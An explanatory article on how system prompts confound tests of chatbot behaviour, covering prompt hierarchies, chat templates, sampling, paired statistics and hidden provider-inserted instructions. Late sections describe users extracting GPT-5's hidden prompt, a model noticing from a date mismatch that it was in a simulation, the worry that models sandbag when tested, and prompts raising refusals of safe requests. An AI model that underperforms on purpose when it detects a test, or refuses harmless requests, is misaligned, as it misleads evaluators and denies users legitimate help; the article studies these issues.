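# System prompts as a control variable in tests of chatbot behaviour

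## System prompts, chat interfaces and APIs

A system prompt is a block of instructions placed before the user's first message in a conversation with a chatbot. The company or developer running the service usually writes it, and the user usually never sees it. It may give the chatbot a name and today's date, set a tone, rule out some subjects or list the tools the chatbot can use. The text the user types is called the user message. A chatbot's answer depends on the system prompt, the user message and the language model, so anyone studying how a chatbot behaves (whether it flatters people, say, or answers medical questions correctly) needs to know which system prompt was used before attributing an answer to the model.

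Much of the content in these prompts is mundane. The website and apps for Claude, Anthropic's model, start every conversation with a system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it supplies up-to-date information, such as which Anthropic products exist, and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 includes an instruction, quoted by Lawfare, to leave out bullet points, headers and bold type if the person asks for minimal formatting.

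More than one party can write parts of a system prompt. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain in which the model's developer writes a first layer, a company that builds an application on the model appends its own, and the user's message comes last. Each party sees only its own contribution, and possibly nobody knows the whole text. To test whether the placement of information matters, the researchers told six commercial models which demographic group the audience belonged to, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user message, and asked for descriptions of various social groups. In all six models, the descriptions showed more bias when the information was in the system prompt.

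### What training fixes and what the prompt adds

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved version of those weights. Developers usually begin by training on a huge corpus of text, which produces what Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* calls a base model, and then train it further on conversations. The effects of this training are stored in the weights, so they are present in every conversation with that checkpoint, including those without a system prompt. A system prompt affects only the conversations in which the model reads it. It doesn't change the weights, and an operator can replace it in an afternoon.

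System prompts are easy to confuse with the long documents about desired behaviour that developers write for use in training, such as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Willison (2026) describes in *Claude's new constitution* how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long statement of its values that was not in its system prompt, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the company had used the document in training. The constitution that Anthropic later published is over 35,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for the same model.

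A system prompt and a model's weights can affect replies in ways that look identical to a user. OpenAI's guide for developers describes GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company launched in November 2026, as more concise by default than earlier models. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the guide suggests developers moving to the model revisit instructions such as "be concise" in their system prompts. If an application built on this model gives a curt reply, a user can't tell from the reply alone whether the curtness comes from such an instruction or from the weights.

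### One question by two routes

Most people use chatbots through a consumer interface, a website or app such as chatgpt.com or claude.ai. Developers and researchers can also send requests to a model through an API, or programming interface. Each request specifies a model and a list of messages, and may include a system prompt.

Harbour is an invented chat service built on a model that is also available through an API. Its operator has written this system prompt: "You are Harbour, a warm and upbeat assistant. Encourage the user's plans. Answer in under 60 words." A user asks Harbour, "I'm quitting my job next month to sell candles online. Is that a good idea?" A researcher sends the same question through the API with no system prompt. The model receives the following.

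| Order in the input | Through Harbour's app | Through the API, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First | System message: "You are Harbour, a warm and upbeat assistant. Encourage the user's plans. Answer in under 60 words." | User message: "I'm quitting my job next month to sell candles online. Is that a good idea?" |
| Second | User message: "I'm quitting my job next month to sell candles online. Is that a good idea?" | Nothing further |

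The app might well return two sentences of congratulation, while the API returns several paragraphs about savings and the market for candles. Someone who saw only the app's reply could wrongly report that the model is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users when they don't warrant it. Someone who saw only the API's reply could make a different mistake and report that Harbour's customers get sober advice.

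Real services differ in much the same way. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their chat interfaces and their APIs. They note that chat interfaces prepend hidden system prompts that a default API request lacks. When Anthropic revises the prompt in its apps, the change does not apply to the API. The right-hand column of the table simplifies some real API requests, since a provider may insert its own text and some models come with default instructions.

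### How separate messages become one text

The table shows messages as separate items, but a language model continues a single sequence of tokens. The chat template is the rule that turns the messages into that sequence. It puts special tokens around each message to mark its start, its end and the role of its source.

Hugging Face gives an example with Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The system message is an instruction to be a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate, and the user message is a question about how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template puts a marker for the system or user role before each message and an end marker after it. It then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there, explaining in pirate dialect that helicopters are not food. Without that last marker, a model may continue the user's message instead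 of replying to it.

Chat templates differ even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same base model, but the first uses markers for the beginning and end of an instruction, while the second uses markers that name the speaker. Hugging Face warns that such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. A commercial API applies the template out of sight, but researchers who run open weights must make sure it is applied. In lm-evaluation-harness, a program for running benchmarks, users do this by setting a flag, according to its *Chat Templates* guide.

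Some templates also have a separate role for developers. According to XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, the system message for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, holds settings such as reasoning effort and facts such as the model's knowledge cutoff, and a separate developer message follows it. In OpenAI's sample code for the format, the system message sets the reasoning effort to high and the developer message says "Always respond in riddles". System, developer and user messages are all part of the same string of tokens.

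### Which instruction wins

Since everything arrives as one string, a model gives some parts priority only because its developer trained it to. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, sets out the intended order. The October 2025 edition defines system messages as those OpenAI itself adds, developer messages as those from whoever builds the application, and user messages as input from end users (OpenAI, 2025). In ordinary usage, "system prompt" covers both system and developer messages. If Harbour ran on an OpenAI model, the text its operator wrote would count as a developer message.

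OpenAI calls the ranking a chain of command. Root rules rank highest. They come only from the Spec, and no message can override them. System instructions come next, followed by developer instructions and then the user's. Guidelines rank lowest, as defaults that even hints from context can override. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier replies carry no authority, so the model should treat an order inside a pasted email as information rather than an instruction.

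To apply the ranking, the model should first collect every instruction in the Spec and the messages that might be relevant to the request. It should then discard any that conflicts with the wording or evident intent of a higher-ranking instruction, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that looks like a mistake. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives two examples. A user who asks for a roasting should generally get one, because the request outranks a low-level policy against abuse, whereas a request for help with a bomb is blocked by a hard rule. Suppose the candle seller's message had ended with "be brutally honest". Where this conflicted with Harbour's instruction to encourage people's plans, Harbour's instruction would take priority. The person would see the chatbot ignore a plain request and would have no way of knowing that Harbour's instruction was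 the reason.

OpenAI published a new edition of the Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced it, describes a document reorganised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the text with the previous version and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", with the Spec still the only source of root instructions. Anthropic defines a similar set of parties, which it calls "principals", whose wishes Claude has to weigh: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its API, and end users.

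The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, and Neumann and colleagues cite research in which models struggled to keep to complex constraints, particularly over long dialogues. A researcher therefore can't assume that a model followed its system prompt. Leaving out the system prompt doesn't remove the Spec's influence either, because OpenAI trains its models on the Spec's principles.

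### Why the same question gets different answers

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, even when the weights and every message are held fixed. The model writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random, a process called sampling. One different draw near the start can change the rest of the answer.

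A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the reply to the candle seller has begun "That sounds", and at a temperature of 1 the next word is "exciting" with probability 0.6, "risky" with 0.3 and "hard" with 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 moves these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Raising it to 2 flattens them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks "exciting" every time. (A hosted service may still vary a little at that setting, because rounding in the arithmetic can depend on how its servers group requests.) Another common setting, top-p, cuts off the unlikely end of the list. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps the smallest set of likeliest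 tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, so "hard" drops out.

At a temperature of 1, two runs with the same input would choose different words at this point 54% of the time. A single cheerful reply from Harbour's app and a single sober reply from the API could therefore differ by chance alone. Wang and colleagues put every query to each system five times. They also point out that a provider's chat interface and API may have different default sampling settings.

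### Where a surprising answer comes from

A chat product and an API may not serve the same checkpoint. Companies do not generally reveal which checkpoint produced a given chat reply, so Wang and colleagues matched each chat product to the closest model name they could find in the API. Some of those names contain a date, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, but others, such as gpt-5.3-chat-latest, could stay the same while the underlying weights changed. Two entries in a product's menu may also share the same weights. The researchers matched both Gemini 3 Flash Fast and Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to a single API model, with the thinking level set to low for Fast and high for Thinking.

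When the candle seller gets a burst of encouragement in Harbour's app, the cause may be the weights, which might produce flattery under any instructions. It may also be the system prompt, random variation between responses, or another part of the product, such as a memory of earlier chats in which the person asked for support. Moving the question to the API removes Harbour's prompt, but it can also change the checkpoint, the sampling settings and the rest of the product, so a sober answer from the API does not show that Harbour's system prompt caused the cheerful one. Because Wang and colleagues had this difficulty with real systems, they declined to attribute the gaps they found to any single mechanism without further evidence.

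## How to use a system prompt as a control variable

To test whether Harbour's system prompt made the chatbot flatter the candle seller, a researcher can stay on the API, where they write the system prompt themselves. They ask the same checkpoint the same questions, at the same sampling settings, with Harbour's prompt and then without it. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the prompt is the cause.

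This experiment varies the prompt on purpose, so the prompt is the treatment. Strictly speaking, a prompt is a control variable only when researchers hold it constant, as they do in many studies of something else, such as which of two models gives better medical advice. They give both models the same prompt, record it and keep it unchanged throughout the study. However, the model that gives better medical advice under one prompt may give worse advice under another, and researchers who use only one prompt can't detect that.

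### What counts as the effect of a prompt

The effect of a prompt is the average outcome with it minus the average outcome without it, for the same model, questions and settings. For a model m and a prompt s,

effect(m, s) = Ȳ(m, s) − Ȳ(m, 0)

where Ȳ is the average score of the answers in a condition and 0 stands for the baseline. If a sycophantic answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, the averages are simply rates of sycophancy.

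On this definition, a prompt's effect depends on the questions and the model. Harbour's instruction to encourage the user's plans may change many answers about quitting a job and none about the capital of Peru, and it may have no effect on another model. The exact wording can matter too. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) wrote three versions of every type of prompt they tested, 72 prompts in all, so their results don't depend on one phrasing.

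Researchers often use a language model to grade the answers, which requires a separate grading prompt. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 grading prompts on a single grader. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers graded as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and rewording alone could move it by 20 points. That is larger than many effects of system prompts, so the grading prompt has to be identical in both conditions. It also helps not to tell the grader which condition an answer came from. Gupta and Tanwisuth showed their grader only the answer.

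### Four versions of "without"

"Without the prompt" can mean several things. The simplest is to send no system message, as Gupta and Tanwisuth did in their no-prompt condition. The answers then show how a checkpoint behaves without operator instructions, as long as neither the provider nor the chat template adds its own.

This baseline can mislead when the system prompt also sets the answer format. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tested a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, on a set of online comments, with and without a system prompt telling it to respond only "True" or "False". With no worked examples and no system prompt, nearly all of its responses broke the required format. Adding the system prompt made nearly all of them comply. A naive calculation would attribute a huge gain in accuracy to the prompt, when much of the gain came from producing answers that the scoring software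 could read. Putting any format instruction in the user message in both conditions avoids this problem.

A researcher can also send a system message containing an empty string. This can differ from sending no system message, because a chat template may still write the markers of a system turn around the empty text, so the model receives slightly different tokens. Comparing the two conditions shows whether the presence of a system turn alone changes the answers.

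A short neutral prompt, usually "You are a helpful assistant.", works rather like a placebo. Using it as the baseline shows what Harbour's particular instructions add beyond the effect of having an ordinary instruction. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) offer evidence on how close such prompts are to having no system prompt. They ran 100 questions through 17 open models, with 20 system prompts and with none, and compared the activity inside each layer. On average across the 14 smaller models, minimal prompts changed about 5% of the layers by more than the researchers' threshold, while prompts that assigned a persona changed about 50%.

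That is somewhat reassuring, but safety instructions scored about 7% on the same measure, statistically indistinguishable from the minimal prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that safety instructions do change how often models refuse, so a small change inside the network does not guarantee that the answers stay the same. Anyone who wants to treat a neutral prompt as equivalent to no prompt should run both and compare the answers.

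The last option is the full system prompt of a deployed product. Researchers can use it to study how the model behaves for the product's users and how that behaviour would change if the operator added or removed a line. These prompts can be long and specific. For example, the one Anthropic publishes for its apps includes an instruction to treat the rest of a conversation with extreme caution once Claude has refused a request for child safety reasons. That line could change the results of a study of how Claude handles sensitive topics.

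The choice between product prompts may matter less for other behaviours. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use long-term memories of a user, replaced its usual ChatGPT-style prompt with prompts modelled on Claude's and Gemini's and found no systematic difference, but on only 50 samples. With 50 independent answers per condition and a failure rate near one half, the margin of error on a difference is about 20 points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also compared product prompts only with one another, so it doesn't show how any of them compares with no prompt.

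### Two hundred answers in each condition

Suppose the researcher studying Harbour draws 200 questions from a large pool and collects one answer to each with no system message. They then draw another 200 questions from the same pool and collect one answer to each under Harbour's prompt. A grader finds 60 sycophantic answers in the first sample (30%) and 90 in the second (45%), so the estimated effect of the prompt is an increase of 15 percentage points.

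Another pair of samples would give a somewhat different figure. For two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁] = √[0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.45 × 0.55/200] ≈ 0.048

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 6 to 24 points. Chance alone is a poor explanation for a gap like this. The size of the effect remains quite uncertain, and halving the width of the interval would take four times as many answers.

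The formula assumes that the answers are independent. If the researcher had instead collected five answers to each of 40 questions, the true uncertainty would usually be larger, because answers to the same question tend to be similar.

An easier way to gain precision is to ask the same 200 questions in both conditions and compare the answers question by question. Almost any chatbot will give flattering answers to some questions, while no chatbot will to others. Pairing removes the noise that arises when the conditions use separate samples and one may, by chance, include more of the questions that prompt flattery.

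Say the totals come out as before, 60 and 90. Behind them, 50 questions produce a sycophantic answer in both conditions and 100 in neither. Another 40 produce one only with the prompt, and 10 only without it. The estimate is still (40 − 10)/200, or 15 points, but the standard error is now

SE = √[40 + 10 − (40 − 10)²/200] / 200 ≈ 0.034

and the interval shrinks to about 8 to 22 points. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 50 questions on which the conditions disagree. If the prompt had no effect, those should split about evenly, like tosses of a coin. A split at least as lopsided as 40 to 10 would turn up about twice in 100,000 tries. Had the answers in the two conditions been unrelated, pairing would have gained nothing, so the benefit depends on the questions differing among themselves.

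*FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, compared system prompts on the same scenarios. Under a baseline prompt of 2,000 words, four assistants failed between 29% and 75% of 100 scenarios. Three prompts that stressed accuracy cut those rates by 22 to 65 percentage points. Two of the three replaced the baseline text and, as the researchers point out, also dropped its persona and asked for short replies. For those two, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop came from the instruction to be accurate.

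### Comparing two models

The problem gets worse when the model changes as well. Suppose a journalist tests model A through an API with no system prompt and finds 30% sycophantic answers, then tests model B under Harbour's prompt and finds 45%. To conclude that B is the more sycophantic model, or that Harbour's prompt encourages sycophancy, the journalist would also need the rate for B without the prompt.

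| If model B without the prompt would give | Difference between the models, without the prompt | Effect of the prompt on B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 points | +15 points |
| 45% | +15 points | 0 points |
| 60% | +30 points | −15 points |

Every row fits the journalist's data equally well. In the last row, Harbour's prompt actually reduces sycophancy. The algebra shows why:

Ȳ(B, s) − Ȳ(A, 0) = [Ȳ(B, 0) − Ȳ(A, 0)] + [Ȳ(B, s) − Ȳ(B, 0)]

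The journalist has measured the left-hand side of the equation. The two brackets on the right are the difference between the models and the effect of the prompt, and collecting more answers under the same two conditions won't show how much each contributes.

In a two-by-two design, the researcher runs models A and B on the same questions, each with and without the prompt. The results show the prompt's effect on each model and the gap between the models in either condition. They also give the interaction, which is the effect on B minus the effect on A. An interaction near zero means that the prompt moves both models by about the same amount. Interactions are harder to estimate precisely than single effects, because the errors of all four averages go into them. With 200 separate answers per condition and rates like Harbour's, the margin of error is about 13 points for the interaction, against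 9 for a single effect.

The same layout works for any two factors that might interact. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) crossed the system prompt with the user message, giving each either neutral or security-minded wording, and measured recall, the share of the cases a model should catch that it does catch. With both texts neutral, Gemini 3 Flash caught 52.8%. A security-minded user message alone raised this to 67.4%, and a security-minded system prompt alone raised it to 98.5%. With both, recall was 85.7%. Averaged over the two system prompts, the security-minded user message raised recall by only 0.9 points, because a gain of about 15 points under the neutral system prompt was nearly cancelled by a loss of about 13 under the security-minded one.

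### One safety test, with and without the product's prompt

Anthropic reports results of this form in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the account of testing released with the model. The company ran several safety tests twice, once without a system prompt and once with claude.ai's prompt. The tests below used multi-turn conversations, and the score is the share of conversations that Anthropic judged appropriate.

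| Topic of the conversations | Model | No system prompt | claude.ai prompt | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) | +27 points |
| Suicide and self-harm | Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) | +8 points |
| Child safety | Sonnet 5 | 88% (± 3) | 96% (± 2) | +8 points |
| Child safety | Sonnet 4.6 | 92% (± 3) | 85% (± 4) | −7 points |

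On suicide and self-harm, the older model scores higher without the prompt and the newer one scores higher with it. Neither gap between the models is clearly larger than chance would produce, and Anthropic calls the one without the prompt non-significant. The prompt's effect on Sonnet 5 is much more certain. It lies between about 15 and 39 points if the margins are 95% intervals and the samples are independent. On child safety, the claude.ai prompt improved one model's score and lowered the other's, so anyone who measured its effect on Sonnet 4.6 alone and assumed the same for Sonnet 5 would have got the direction wrong.

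The table also shows that comparing one model with the prompt to another without it can mislead. Sonnet 5 appears much worse than Sonnet 4.6 when only Sonnet 4.6 has the prompt (63% against 82%), and much better when only Sonnet 5 has it (90% against 74%).

The size of a prompt's effect depends heavily on the test. When Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 on single messages about suicide and self-harm that posed a potential risk, 98.80% of its replies were harmless without the prompt and 99.82% with it. A model that already scores near 99% has almost no room to improve, so a researcher who ran only this test might conclude that the prompt hardly matters. In the long conversations, the prompt helped with some behaviours more than others. Sonnet 5 tended to introduce a diagnosis, usually depression, that the user hadn't mentioned. Anthropic saw the same tendency in Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5,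 but found that the system prompt did less to curb it in Sonnet 5.

Readers can't calculate the system prompt's effect for other tests in the card. Anthropic reports results for political even-handedness only with its public system prompt, and results for a benchmark of social stereotypes only without a system prompt.

### When the prompt only makes a model more cautious

In the child safety tests, the claude.ai prompt also raised the share of harmless single requests that Sonnet 5 refused, from 0.63% to 1.35%. Both rates are low, but the increase suggests a problem with using a refusal rate as the outcome. A prompt can raise the rate by helping a model tell dangerous requests from safe ones, or by making it more likely to refuse any request.

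Gupta and Tanwisuth separated these with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe ones, and let z turn a rate into the matching position on a standard normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model's refusals distinguish unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means it refuses both kinds of request more readily.

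Thirteen models received the same questions under different system prompts. Prompts that put refusal first gave an average c of 0.302, and prompts that put answering first gave 0.553. All 13 models were more inclined to refuse under the refusal-first prompts. Average d′ varied much less, between 2.25 and 2.46 for the types of prompt that differed most clearly. More detailed instructions lowered c further but had no significant effect on d′. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, lowering c from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%.

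The pattern held when the researchers restricted the analysis to smaller sets of questions. However, the evidence on the strongest models is limited, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt to keep costs down. The grading is also not very reliable, since a person who checked 105 of the answers agreed with the automatic label on 69% of them. The statistical tests left out the condition with no system prompt, so they compare only different kinds of system prompt.

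### Moving the same information into the system prompt

Researchers measure a prompt effect by comparing a model's behaviour with and without a given text. In *Position is Power*, Neumann and colleagues instead compared the effects of putting the same information in the system prompt and in the user message. They tested six models from 2024, a larger and a smaller one from each of three developers, at a temperature of 0. Their 50 demographic groups came from categories that European data protection law treats as sensitive, such as religion, health and political opinion, plus some gender descriptors.

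The researchers told the model which group its audience belonged to, either in the system prompt ("You are talking to ...") or in the user message ("I am ..."). In two other conditions, they only hinted at the group through tastes, habits and values. A default condition gave no information about the audience.

In the first task, the model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for every audience, and a classifier scored how negative each description was. For each described group, the researchers subtracted the least negative score across audiences from the most negative, then averaged these ranges over all the groups. A high average means that how negatively a model described a group, such as centrists, depended heavily on the supposed reader. The table shows the average range when the audience was given in the system prompt minus the average range when it was given in the user message.

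| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: 0.127 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B: 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.197 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.335 |

GPT-4o mini showed effectively no gap, although Neumann and colleagues describe the gap as consistent across all six models. In every pair, the larger model had the wider gap. Hints produced smaller gaps for the Claude and Gemini models, and for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B the gap turned slightly negative. When the system prompt identified the audience as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in one answer that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality", but when the user message contained the same fact, it described them neutrally, as people who draw on ideas from left and right.

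The second task was about decisions. The researchers wrote 40 scenarios in eight areas, including healthcare, disaster response and legal rights, and asked the models to rank four cases by priority. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, this is the number of pairs of cases that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1. In one organ transplant scenario with a Black user, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt gave the user's identity and A, B, C, D when the user message did. Five of the six pairs agree and one doesn't, so τ is 4/6, or about 0.67. (With the identity in the system prompt, the model also wrote its reply in an imitation of Black American speech.)

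For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, explicit information moved the rankings further from the default when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user message. Hints moved the larger models' rankings further when they were in the user message. The researchers compared the two placements directly and found that the resulting rankings often differed, even where both were similarly far from the default. Comparing each ranking only with the default would not have shown this.

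The effect of position is harder to isolate than the paper's title suggests, because the prompts also differed in wording. The explicit system prompt had a second sentence, absent from the user message, telling the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that follows this instruction will naturally describe centrists as a socialist might, wherever the instruction appears. The system prompt with the audience information also lacked the sentence "You are a helpful assistant.", which the other conditions had. A two-by-two design would separate these effects by testing the identity in each position, with and without the extra instruction. The study shows that a plausible way of writing audience information into a system prompt can change a model's answers substantially, but it gives much weaker evidence that moving identical words would do the same.

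### Whether an artificial baseline is worth having

An empty system prompt is a questionable baseline. It is itself an input, and developers' training determines how a model responds to it, so there is no special reason to treat it as neutral. It is also rare in ordinary use. Every conversation on claude.ai begins with Anthropic's prompt, so Sonnet 5's 63% on suicide and self-harm, measured without a system prompt, doesn't describe the chatbot that claude.ai users talk to.

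The objection is right about that 63%, which would be a poor estimate of what happens on claude.ai. It has less force against differences. Suppose that a researcher tests two prompts on the same model, each against the same odd baseline. Subtracting one effect from the other gives

[Ȳ(m, s₁) − Ȳ(m, 0)] − [Ȳ(m, s₂) − Ȳ(m, 0)] = Ȳ(m, s₁) − Ȳ(m, s₂)

and the baseline drops out. It only has to be the same for both prompts, and it can be as unrealistic as you like.

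Giving every model an empty system prompt doesn't fully control a comparison between them. Each model may respond to the empty prompt in its own way, as Phi-3.5-mini did when it ignored the answer format, and those differences affect the result. Anthropic has said that it runs its suicide and self-harm evaluations without a system prompt for "a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies". That seems a reasonable motive for a developer trying to improve the weights, but "underlying" is a bit too strong. Sonnet 4.6 scored above Sonnet 5 on these conversations without the prompt and below it with the prompt, and it's not clear why the ordering without the prompt should count as the truer one.

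The bare condition is also less artificial than the objection implies, because a developer can build an app on the API without writing any safety instructions, and its users then get something close to that condition. Anthropic encourages developers whose users could be in distress to adopt language similar to that in its own prompt.

To study a product, a researcher can start from its full system prompt and remove parts of it. Harbour's operator could delete "Encourage the user's plans" and keep the name, the warm tone and the 60-word limit. The difference in sycophancy between the two versions would be the effect of that sentence in the product as customers use it. That effect may well differ from the effect of the sentence on its own, since an instruction to be warm and upbeat might already produce most of the flattery.

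## Instructions that remain when the researcher supplies none

A researcher who sends the candle seller's question through an API with no system message controls only their own part of the input. The provider can add instructions on its servers before the input reaches the model. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the chat template can add instructions on the researcher's own computer. If either happens, the researcher records a baseline with no system prompt although the model received one.

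### How GPT-5 knew the date

On 15 August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API without supplying a system prompt, and it answered "2025-08-15". When he repeated the request with the system prompt "speak french", it gave the correct date in French. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) took this as confirmation that OpenAI was adding the date to API requests in an invisible prompt.

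That conclusion seems right. GPT-5's training ended before its release, so its weights can't contain the date on which somebody uses it, and a guess would almost certainly have been wrong. The date must have reached the model with the request. Willison's system prompt did not replace the inserted text, because GPT-5 followed his instruction to answer in French and still gave the date. The test can't show whether OpenAI inserted anything else.

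OpenAI had altered developers' prompts before, appending a sentence about the knowledge cutoff (the date at which training data ends) to the system message for GPT-4o mini. It confirmed this in a reply to *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a thread on its developer forum. OpenAI said that without the sentence the model made more mistakes about events of the past year, and that it hadn't wanted to rely on every developer to read the documentation and add it. It also called its failure to document the change "a miss".

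### Recovered text on format and tone

Developers then tried to get GPT-5 to repeat the rest of its instructions. Willison quotes a text that Tommy Hughes extracted. It includes the date, a notice that developers are reaching the model through an API and that code may need to parse its output, and a "desired oververbosity" of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. *TO OPENAI*, a forum complaint from the same month, contains another text, with instructions for GPT-5 to avoid Markdown, LaTeX and tables unless someone asks for them.

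This is weaker evidence than the date, because a model asked for its instructions can invent plausible ones (a later section covers how to judge such text). Willison couldn't confirm Hughes's version, but when he asked GPT-5 to explain its oververbosity setting, it answered that the setting was about 3 out of 10. His question included the word "oververbosity" but not the number, so the match is some evidence for Hughes's version. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide that also covers older models, partly supports the formatting instruction. It states that GPT-5 in the API does not use Markdown by default, though OpenAI could have produced that behaviour through training alone.

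One recovered text is directly relevant to the Harbour study. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a forum thread from February 2026, a developer posted instructions that apparently came from GPT-5.2. They tell the model to use a warm and honest tone and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" and openings such as "Great question". If the text is genuine, anyone who measured this model's sycophancy without supplying a system prompt had an instruction against sycophancy in the baseline. A low rate might then be partly due to OpenAI's wording, and the measured effect of Harbour's prompt would be the effect of adding it to that wording.

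Inserted facts can also be wrong. dmarkin, in *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, reported that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, attributed the date to its system prompt and would not confirm later facts. OpenAI's documentation puts the cutoff at 31 August 2025. A respondent in the thread reproduced the error and thought the platform's own prompt might be responsible. That isn't certain, because a cutoff doesn't change from day to day and the model could have learned the wrong one in training. Whatever the cause, a model that treats everything after June 2024 as uncertain will do worse on a test of recent knowledge than its weights would allow.

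### Whether OpenAI still inserts the date

*Using GPT-5.5*, OpenAI's guide for developers, more or less confirms this for GPT-5.5. It advises developers to leave the current date out of their prompts because the model already has it, in UTC, the international reference time. The guide doesn't explain how the model gets the date or quote any inserted text. Willison had asked for documentation of everything that goes into the model, and the guide covers one item.

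Models respond differently when the researcher supplies another date. The developer who started the February thread was testing a scheduling agent on saved search results, so the agent had to treat the date those results were collected as the current date. On 12 February, the developer told four models to behave as though it were 6 February and asked each for the date. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models answered 6 February. GPT-5 mini answered 12 February. It cited a conflict between a developer instruction and the system message, and followed the system message, as OpenAI's chain of command prescribes.

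This is more a demonstration than a measurement, because each model gave only one answer. The other three may also have had an inserted date but deferred to the developer. The developer complained that a test of scheduling had become partly a test of how models resolve contradictory dates.

Making a tool available can also insert a date into the model's context. *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*, a forum report from August 2026, describes a test of GPT-5.6 Luna at about 22:40 on 13 August in Bogotá, when it was already 14 August in UTC. The system message gave the local date and time. Without tools, the model answered 13 August. When the developer made OpenAI's web search available, the model answered 14 August, although it never ran a search. When asked whether its context contained any other statement of the date, it quoted a sentence giving 14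 August that the developer had not written. The answer did not change when the developer used stronger wording, stated the time zone or added a reminder after the user's message.

OpenAI continued to insert a date through at least GPT-5.6 when a request included web search. Its guidance for the GPT-6 family no longer includes the advice about dates, so the company may have stopped inserting one or may only have stopped mentioning it.

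### A simulation with the wrong date

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses, complained in *You can’t eval GPT5 anymore* that GPT-5's access to the true date revealed that it was in a simulation. The simulation gave GPT-5 mini the date 10 August 2026, but the model's reasoning cited a system date of 17 September 2025 and included the option of asking whether to simulate the later date. Another excerpt from its reasoning said that the simulation seemed simplified, since suppliers would accept payment details by email and deliver to storage.

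Andon Labs worries about this because models may behave differently when they know they are in a test. For example, they may sandbag, which means deliberately performing below their ability. In the excerpts, GPT-5 mini noticed the mismatch, but Andon Labs doesn't report whether it then ran the business differently. A researcher could find out by running the same simulation with matching and conflicting dates and comparing the results.

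A respondent who evidently worked at OpenAI suggested a new API parameter for overriding the date, but mainly worried that dozens of small options together make an API confusing. The idea had support in the API team but wasn't a top priority, and according to a later reply it would not happen soon.

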